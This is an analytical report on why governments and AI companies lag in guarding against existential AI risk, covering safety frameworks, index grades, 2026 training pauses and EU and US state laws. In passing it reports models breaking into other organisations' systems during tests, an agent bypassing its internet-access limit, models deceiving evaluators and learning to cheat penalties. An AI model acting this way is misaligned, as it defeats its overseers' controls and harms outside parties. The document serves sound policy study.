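# Why governments and AI companies lag in preventing existential risks from AI: arguments and evidence

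## What is the claim, and what would count as acting in time?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that can do any intellectual work a person can do, and then AI that surpasses people. Many researchers and officials, and several executives at these companies, think such systems could kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. Many of them also think neither the companies nor governments have done enough to prevent this.

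### Existential risk and prevention

The academic study of existential risk goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) applied the term to any risk whose bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. People could survive the second kind of outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists two endpoints besides extinction: a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps in comfort, with no real influence over the future and no realistic way to regain it.

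The word "permanent" separates existential risks from catastrophic ones. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people today, but humanity can eventually recover. The Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, was catastrophic in this sense. Nobody could learn from the mistake after an existential disaster, so Grey and Segerie conclude that prevention is the only adequate response. A preventive measure is a step taken before a catastrophe to make it less likely or less severe. This includes training an emergency team in advance, but not sending it out afterwards.

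Public debate often fails to distinguish between these scales. A team at Harvard's Belfer Center studied how a major AI-enabled terrorist attack might happen, and counted an attack as major if it caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, as co-author Stephen Casper explained in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). Such an attack would be terrible but would come nowhere near ending humanity. It could still be an existential risk factor, which *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines as an event or state of affairs that makes an existential catastrophe more probable. A safeguard against attacks of this size is therefore valuable, but it doesn't show that anyone has guarded against extinction.

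People who worry about AI usually name two routes to disaster. One is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. The other is misuse, in which a person or state uses AI to make weapons of mass harm, such as an engineered pathogen, or to cripple essential computer systems. AI companies name these routes too. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* lists loss of control and cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats among the risks a national framework should address. It also lists recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same.

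### The claim at full strength

Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the training method behind modern chatbots, said in lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The lectures were published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). Christiano ran safety work at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks for himself. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, and that a president would be no more able to stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He would put the odds at roughly even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes the odds will be much better than that, but he thinks the risk is exceptionally high even with realistic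 policy responses, and he wants developers to slow down now.

Christiano stressed that any such number is a personal opinion. His own estimates have been lower. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three.

*The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, goes further and predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. Warnings now come from inside the industry too. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that a good outcome probably requires the whole industry to leave its "default path".

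People who agree that current measures fall short can still disagree about whether to slow down. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, shares the worry, but in GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* he argues that the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first.

Behind all these warnings stand three separate propositions:

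- The risk is serious enough to justify costly prevention.
- The measures now in place fall short of what that risk calls for.
- Some identifiable cause explains the shortfall.

Each premise can be false even if the others are true. President Trump rejects the premise that the risk is serious. When a reporter asked him in September 2026 whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he said he had none, and that his concern was losing to China (Sanger and Volz, *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls fears of a takeover overblown and sees a bigger danger in a few firms controlling AI, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). If they are right, weak safeguards against extinction are not a failure that needs explaining.

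The size of the shortfall also differs between misuse and loss of control. In the Harvard Gazette interview, Casper says companies already have good tools against misuse of models that only their developer can run: training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and watching for suspicious users. A developer that uses them all can make its model very secure, but some don't, and models that anyone can download are hard to safeguard at all. According to Christiano and Wiblin, no proposed fix for loss of control is reliable yet; when trainers penalise a model for cheating, it sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly.

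A company that can't make an AI system safe can still wait or decline to build it. So even if safeguards are missing because nobody knows how to build them, and greed, rivalry or bad government have little to do with it, we still need to explain why companies go ahead and why governments let them.

### Four steps from promise to protection

Measures to prevent existential risks from AI can be sorted on a four-step scale: announced, funded, binding, and shown to work. This is a better way to find out whether they fall short than counting them, because a press release and a working inspection regime would each count as one.

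When a company pledges to let outside experts test each new model for dangerous abilities before release, for example, the measure is "announced". It becomes "funded" when the testers have the staff, computing power and time with the model to find such abilities. It becomes "binding" when an authority can impose a penalty or an order on a company that skips the test. This step was still missing in the United States in November 2026. TVW describes a voluntary arrangement under which developers let intelligence agencies examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, before release. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that companies' voluntary sharing of information with the government would probably prove insufficient as the disadvantages of openness grew for them (CNAS 2025).

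The steps don't always come in order, and a measure can complete one while missing another. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), also a think tank, examined a proposed framework that would require developers to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US agency. The requirement would be binding on paper, but CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement would therefore work only as far as CAISI had the people and tools to keep up with every new model. Without funding for these, its effect would be closer to that of an announcement.

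"Shown to work" is the hardest step, and the one that matters if the danger is real. Evidence for it would include testers catching dangerous abilities that someone deliberately hid in a model, and companies changing or stopping releases because of what testers found. There are reasons to doubt that a test will work by default. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that developers may underestimate a model's danger if their tests leave out what an expert attacker could do with it. TVW mentions reports of models that tried to deceive their evaluators in simulations. A rule can also bind for years without protecting anyone. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear regulation before the 2011 Fukushima accident, which found that serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance.

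### Late compared with what?

"Lag" is a comparison, and people who use the word often leave out the other half of it. Three yardsticks are in common use.

The most obvious test of acting in time is whether governments and companies do what experts recommend. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who left Google DeepMind, wants independent auditors with real access to frontier systems, compulsory reports of possible loss-of-control incidents, and licences for the largest training runs, according to NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026). Lists like his make it easy to see what is missing, but they conflict, so a government could follow one adviser closely and look negligent to another. For example, Turner would slow down the biggest training runs, while the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published a plan with at least 23 recommendations on automated AI research, one of which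 is that Congress should ensure that companies can build data centres in America.

Such lists are also somewhat circular, because most of the people who write them already believe in the danger. Broader panels would help, but they have tended to address other questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, covered how severe each risk is and who is responsible for it, but not whether any remedy would be feasible or effective.

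Other hazardous industries offer a stricter comparison. Most first decide how much risk is tolerable, expressed as the likelihood and severity of harm, then check whether the risk that remains after safeguards is below that level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which considers how likely a medical device is to malfunction, how likely a malfunction is to harm the patient, and how many patients are exposed. In a hypothetical case where a device fails once in 10,000 uses, one failure in ten causes injury, and a million patients each use it once, the regulator should expect ten injuries and can then debate whether that is too many.

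Frontier developers mostly work differently. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise extra safeguards, as a stand-in for risk. Many also judge marginal risk, the danger a new model adds relative to some baseline. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* points out that if the baseline is the previous generation of models, intolerable risks can gradually come to look normal. For example, if each release raised a risk by a tenth over the one before, seven releases would almost double it without any single increase looking alarming.

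Developers might have good reasons to depart from the older methods, since nobody has failure rates for a technology that changes every few months, but they seldom explain those reasons. When *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the companies' published policies, one developer scored 0% for justifying its departures from other industries' norms. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the problem starts earlier, because no society has ever settled how much risk from AI it will accept, whereas nuclear energy had risk thresholds that later safety-critical systems could be held to. These comparisons measure AI against the standards other industries set, which those industries don't always meet, as Fukushima showed.

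The pace of AI also matters. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical systems to understand, constrain and interrupt them. The gap widens when capability grows faster than control. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, similarly says in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that capabilities are accelerating and efforts to reduce the risks aren't keeping up. According to Infobae, Christiano said that on a test made up of freelance jobs of about ten hours each, AI systems now complete about 40% acceptably, up from under 2% a year earlier. He sees no evidence of a slowdown in the next four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

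Yet a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that safeguards may start with a margin to spare, and that a gap that never changes may have been unsafe from the start. Neither side of the gap has an agreed unit of measurement. The pace of AI shows which way things are moving and how long a slow procedure can take before it is too late, but it shows little about the point at which AI becomes unsafe.

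A measure arrives in time if it reaches "shown to work" before AI systems gain the ability it is meant to guard against. This standard depends on a forecast. On Christiano's three-year horizon, a law that takes four years to draft and enforce is too late, while on LeCun's view there may be no deadline. The claim that governments and companies lag is strongest where the yardsticks agree, as they largely do on independent testing before release. Turner asks for outside auditors, medical regulators already demand evidence of safety, and the models keep changing while American screening stays voluntary.

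### Why the shortfall might exist

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman offered one early explanation in an essay for Just Security, written while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft. He saw actions contradicting words and blamed three things.

Chesterman called it a tragedy that those with the most leverage to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, while those with the most interest have the least leverage. Power had moved from the public to the private sector. Industry produced all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models released in 2022, and Google alone spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory in 2021 as the US government allocated to non-defence academic research on AI. States feared that strict rules would drive innovation elsewhere, so most settled for non-binding norms or did nothing. Global institutions were too weak to solve a problem that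 crosses borders. Chesterman had proposed an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he noted that governments negotiated the original while the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still being felt.

Much of this has aged well, although the part about interest now needs qualifying. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both backed a slowdown, and Sanger and Volz found almost no substantive response in Washington. Chesterman had a partial answer ready: large companies may ask for regulation because friendly rules would burden their competitors. A deeper difficulty is that his three factors would produce the same inaction whether the danger was grave or imaginary. He allowed that the fears might be overblown. To get further, one has to take the possible causes separately and ask what each predicts:

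- Officials and executives may hold back because the evidence for an existential risk is too thin or too disputed to justify large costs.
- Competition may punish any company that slows down for safety, by handing customers, investors and staff to a rival that doesn't.
- The costs of a catastrophe would fall mostly on other people, and, in a passage of Matheny's from 2007 that *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes, extinction risks are market failures because whoever pays to reduce them notices no benefit.
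- The United States and China may each refuse limits for fear that the other would pull ahead.
- Voters and officials may neglect prevention in general, since, as the Cambridge researchers Recchia and Belfield argue, unprecedented risks have taught no sharp lesson yet and can take longer to arrive than a politician stays in office.
- Governments may lack the expertise, staff and speed to supervise a technology that a few companies understand far better than they do.
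- Companies may have used lobbying to weaken, delay or displace the rules that would bind them.
- Restraint may simply be the right policy on present evidence, in which case there is no lag.

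## What have AI companies done to prevent a catastrophe?

AI companies have mostly tried to prevent a catastrophe by writing rules for themselves. The most important are safety frameworks, in which a developer says which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic went further and held back some models and training runs, even though this hurt their business somewhat.

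### How a safety framework works

A framework starts from capability thresholds, and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two. In biology, a model counts as "High" if it could give real help to someone with only basic training in the field in making a known biological or chemical weapon. A model counts as "Critical" if it could create entirely new routes to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is much worse than the 50-casualty attacks that the Belfer Center team studied, though still far from extinction.

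Next, the company tests the model. Testers can't safely let a novice work with a real pathogen, so they use substitutes such as exam questions, simulated tasks and trials in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Someone then has to judge whether a high score means the model has crossed the threshold.

If a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, the framework requires safeguards. OpenAI requires them before release for a model it rates High, and during development as well for one it rates Critical, because a Critical model could do damage or be stolen before it is released. The company then decides whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. At OpenAI, the company's leaders make this decision with advice from an internal safety group.

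In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its misuse classifiers, programs that look for dangerous requests and answers, did not meet the standard that more capable models require, and the pause was to last until they improved. That is how a framework should work, but Anthropic set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself, and the public knows about the pause because Amodei chose to write about it.

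Frameworks are also better suited to preventing misuse than loss of control. A company can keep improving a classifier until it blocks enough dangerous requests. But if Christiano is right about loss of control, the company has no adequate safeguard to add, so a framework's value depends almost entirely on whether the company keeps its promise to stop.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below an intolerable level. The companies, which included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), made this promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks and to say at what point a risk would become intolerable. Anthropic had published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published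 theirs by the time of the summit.

Two years later, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they came close to certain red lines, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The reviewers who graded the companies complained of "moving goalposts".

On the four-step scale, the leading companies' frameworks count as funded, because the companies pay for the tests and sometimes act on the results. The frameworks aren't binding as long as the companies can rewrite them. Even where a law requires such a document, a company can write one for the authorities and keep another for itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic did this for SB 53, a California law. He also thinks a company could game a risk report without much difficulty.

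### What the AI Safety Index found

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+.

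| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F | No |
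| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | No |

Existential safety was the weakest area, and six of the nine companies failed it. The summary's text gives the highest grade in this area as C-, but its table shows none above D+. Mistral also got an F for its safety framework, two years after it promised one in Seoul.

The reviewers found some serious attempts, including Anthropic's classifiers, Google DeepMind's commitments to monitor its models and Meta's provisions on loss of control, but still judged these efforts "entirely inadequate". They were also sceptical of two research programmes that much of the industry relies on. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal calculations, while chain-of-thought monitoring involves reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.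 Both might detect misbehaviour, but the reviewers objected that "detection is not prevention". A company would still have to know how to fix the model, or be willing to switch it off.

Little had changed since December 2025, when the index covered the same companies except Mistral. Fortune (2025) reported that every company received a D or an F for existential safety then too. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that the reviewers had found every company racing towards superintelligence and none with a robust strategy for controlling it.

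The changes in overall grades depended on small differences in score. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. xAI missed a D- by 0.05 points. With only seven reviewers, one reviewer changing their mind could shift a score by that much.

The overall grade also measures little of what companies do to prevent extinction, since only four of the 37 indicators concern existential safety and 19 cover current harms and information sharing. A company could raise its average considerably by publishing more and treating today's users better, without getting any closer to controlling a superintelligent system. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model behaves.

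A bigger problem with the evidence is that the reviewers worked mostly from public documents, so a company gets little credit for careful work it does in private and may get too much for writing well. The institute sent out a survey to fill the gaps, but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. All four failed on existential safety. They may have done useful work that they didn't report, or they may have had nothing to report. But Meta and Z.ai answered the survey and also failed, so missing answers can't explain all the bad grades.

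The index's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, isn't neutral. It launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, and it designed the index partly to put reputational pressure on companies. Several members of the panel are well known for worrying about advanced AI. One of them, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, wants companies to prove that they can reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, the standard he says nuclear reactors must meet. Reviewers who thought the danger remote would presumably give higher grades. Mistral complains that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt. It told Axios that open models are a check on a handful of firms deciding in private what is safe for everyone else.

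These objections cast more doubt on the exact grades than on the reviewers' main finding that no company has shown how it would control a system smarter than people. A company with such a plan could prove them wrong by publishing it.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by a university institute with less of a stake in the matter, reaches a similar conclusion about "responsible AI" in general. More organisations have adopted policies and there are more safety benchmarks, but progress is uneven and slower than the spread of AI. Responsible AI here includes data privacy and whether developers or buyers should answer for an AI system, so the report doesn't confirm the Ds and Fs for existential safety. The closest thing to an independent check on those grades is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which also graded documents.

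### How much effort goes into safety?

There are few reliable figures on how much money, staff and computing power AI companies devote to safety, because each company decides what to count as safety work and how much to disclose. Such figures would offer a way to assess companies' efforts without having to judge their documents.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks and informing the public about them, but he didn't give a number in the essay. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligence. Less than a year later it dissolved the team, and people familiar with the work told reporters that the team had never received anything like that share. A pledge of this kind counts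 only as "announced" until someone outside the company can check how much computing power it provided.

Anthropic has since published some rough staff numbers. By the end of November 2026, it had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. These people came from the teams that build and run its models. That makes the move more impressive than hiring the same number from outside, because it also takes people away from capability work. But these numbers don't show how many people remain on capabilities, or how much computing power the new safety staff can use.

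Even honestly reported figures would be hard to compare, because some work serves both safety and business, and a company could count all of it as safety or almost none of it. In the same announcement, Amodei said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That work makes it harder for a hostile state to steal a dangerous model, but it also protects the company's trade secrets. Alignment research is meant to stop a model from acting against people, but it also makes the model better at doing what customers ask.

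### What the companies held back in 2026

A delay is easier to interpret than a staffing figure because a company gives something up when it delays, however people define safety.

The clearest early example of a precaution is Anthropic's decision to hold back its model Mythos. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sharply critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. This came before the run of incidents that companies disclosed from July onwards, in which AI models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. But the same post says an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

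OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in late summer after incidents involving their models. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for release. It stopped more work in September, after an agent in a training run bypassed a limit on its internet access. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations, said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments (simulated tasks in which a model practises) for several weeks.

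In late September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to weigh the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. This halt is harder to classify. It was fully preventive for that model, since it came before release. But it also came two months after the Hugging Face incident, while the US government and the press were watching, and it's hard to know whether OpenAI would have done the same in the spring.

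On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns general abilities from a huge body of data, and it comes well before any release. This step got the most attention, but many headlines misreported it. Nolan (2026) is headlined *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, although she writes in the article that Anthropic had pushed back training. Johnson also reports the six weeks as a delay to the public release.

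Amodei's essay described two other delays. One was the pause in general release while Anthropic improves its classifiers. In the other, Anthropic limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the release pause from the training delay and adds that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months. It released updated versions of Mythos and Fable, its most advanced models, on 9 November.

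Anthropic delayed the training because it wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works and that a thief would need to copy it, and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that the delay was not caused by a security incident or a credible fear of one. Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It is also replacing outside software with its own and, before adopting new training methods, checking whether they would make models harder to monitor. If the progress by January isn't good enough, the delay will continue.

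This is the best example so far of a company slowing down before something goes wrong with the model in question. It is still somewhat connected to the summer's events, because Amodei wrote in September that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that a slower pace was needed.

Anthropic also promised to try a waiting period meant to slow recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use.

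On the same day, OpenAI said in a statement signed by its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. It asked other developers to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that the statement includes no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

The table places these steps on the four-step scale. A pause counts as "funded" here if the company has actually borne its cost.

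| Measure | Before or after an incident? | Furthest step reached |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June | Before the disclosures of the summer | Funded |
| OpenAI pauses training, August and September | After | Funded |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments, August | After | Funded |
| OpenAI halts GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Before release of this model, after incidents with others | Funded |
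| Anthropic delays pre-training, November to January | No incident behind it, according to Amodei | Funded |
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | No incident behind it | Announced, as an experiment |
| OpenAI's statement on superintelligence | No specific incident behind it | Announced |

Companies can reverse any of these steps without penalty. The lasting value of a pause depends on what the company builds in the meantime, and no one outside the companies has yet shown that the new safeguards work.

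### How much time does a six-week delay buy?

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that these companies are also rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By that measure he has a point, since six weeks could be half of a three-month lead.

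The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training will put off the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Eli Lifland (2026), who works there, reports this model-based estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and notes that the group thinks it is slightly too low. The estimate is so low because Anthropic hasn't stopped its research. Staff can keep finding better methods during the six weeks, and the next model will benefit from them when training begins.

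The 14-day waiting period got much less press, but the group expects it to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress that the group expects, the wait would apply repeatedly to the AI systems that help build their successors. According to the model, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of almost all office work by about four. Amodei wants a law that would make the wait 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

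These estimates are medians from very wide distributions, and they come from a model whose assumptions other forecasters may reject. They also don't measure improvements in security and alignment, which were Anthropic's stated aims. If six weeks of work stops someone from stealing the next model, it will have been worth doing even if it delays dangerous capabilities by only three days. But the estimates do undermine the idea that Anthropic has slowed the frontier very much.

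Lifland and his colleagues think many years of slowdown are needed, and they want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Amodei disagrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build the technology first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded otherwise.

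The disagreement is largely about how hard the problem is. If careful engineering can make AI safe, then more security staff, better classifiers and occasional delays of a few weeks are the right sort of response. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic looks great to people who think the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, while things look grim to people who think the problems are much harder than that. He is in the second group, and complains that Amodei asserts that AI can be safe without explaining why he believes it or how he would find out if he were wrong.

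### Can anyone check?

Critics also object that the public has to take the companies' word for most of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, and Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside will see the day training starts. Anthropic also decides when the model is safe enough to train. During the 14 days, the new model may be used for safety research but not for capability research, and Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety research.

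According to the post, Anthropic had already told investors in October, in the filing for its stock-market listing, that it had put off pre-training a new model for more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the author believes Anthropic did postpone something. But the timing bothers him, because Anthropic presented the delay to investors as a business risk before the listing and to everyone else as safety leadership afterwards, when its shares rose on the news. He admits he can't prove anyone planned it that way.

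The best step AI companies have taken so far is to use embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with almost the same access as an employee. They check whether the developer's safety practices are adequate and whether it follows them. Anthropic has brought in METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, along with SecureBio and Accenture. OpenAI has also committed to using embedded evaluators. This gives some support to Amodei's argument that a company can start a "race to the top", in which responsible practices spread because recruits, customers and the press reward them.

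METR's first results suggest that the access is useful. Its researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, and in November they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. They attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI. This finding is more credible than a press release because a company that wanted to look cautious is unlikely to have chosen it. But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz says that the labs are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly because the labs have intellectual property to hide.

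So the evaluators count as funded too. They can find a problem and may be able to tell the public about it, but they can't make a company fix it. Amodei doesn't claim they can. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and that a single careless developer could put the public at risk even if most others behaved well. He wants the government to have the power to block a model's training or release.

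## What have governments required of AI companies?

Hardly any government can block a model's training, a power Amodei wants governments to have. Several American states have passed laws that make AI companies publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's law makes them report serious incidents and reduce the risks they find, but doesn't make them publish a plan. These rules go further than the companies' own pledges because they are binding. The US Congress is considering stronger rules but hasn't passed any.

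### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the strongest AI law in force. It places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk that a very capable model will do large-scale harm to public health, safety, basic rights or society as a whole. Examples in the preamble include help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves, and problems of human control. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ individual calculations.

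A company with such a model has to test it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It also has to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan the size of a training run in advance, so this deadline can arrive before the model is finished, but the company doesn't have to wait for the Commission's permission to proceed.

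In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that gives companies one way to comply. It lists four risks that they should always assess: weapons of mass harm, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must find another way to show that they meet them. Signatories still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, a question that most hazardous industries settle first.

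The duties took effect in August 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce them. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and tell a company to restrict a model's sale in the EU or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

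The Commission's power to make a company withdraw a model is the closest thing to an off switch in any of these laws, but it covers only the European market. The Commission would probably have little authority over a developer that trained a model in Texas and used it only to speed up its own research. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about loss of control, because recursive self-improvement would start with models that companies use internally.

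### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a safety framework and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk from the models they use internally. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

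The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping someone with a weapon of mass harm, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Extinction would count, but the law treats it the same as an attack that kills 51 people.

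SB 53 sets no limit on how much of this risk a company may take. Each company chooses its own thresholds and must follow them, which gives it a reason to word them vaguely, since a precise promise is easier to break. The law gives nobody the power to stop a model, but the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's main duties.

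New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a bill in Congress lists SB 315 with the California and New York laws as a closely related statute.

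California also passed two laws in 2026, SB 813 on organisations that verify AI safety and AB 1405 on AI auditors. The laws could make outside checks more trustworthy, which matters because a company can currently choose its own evaluators and decide what they see.

### China and the United Kingdom

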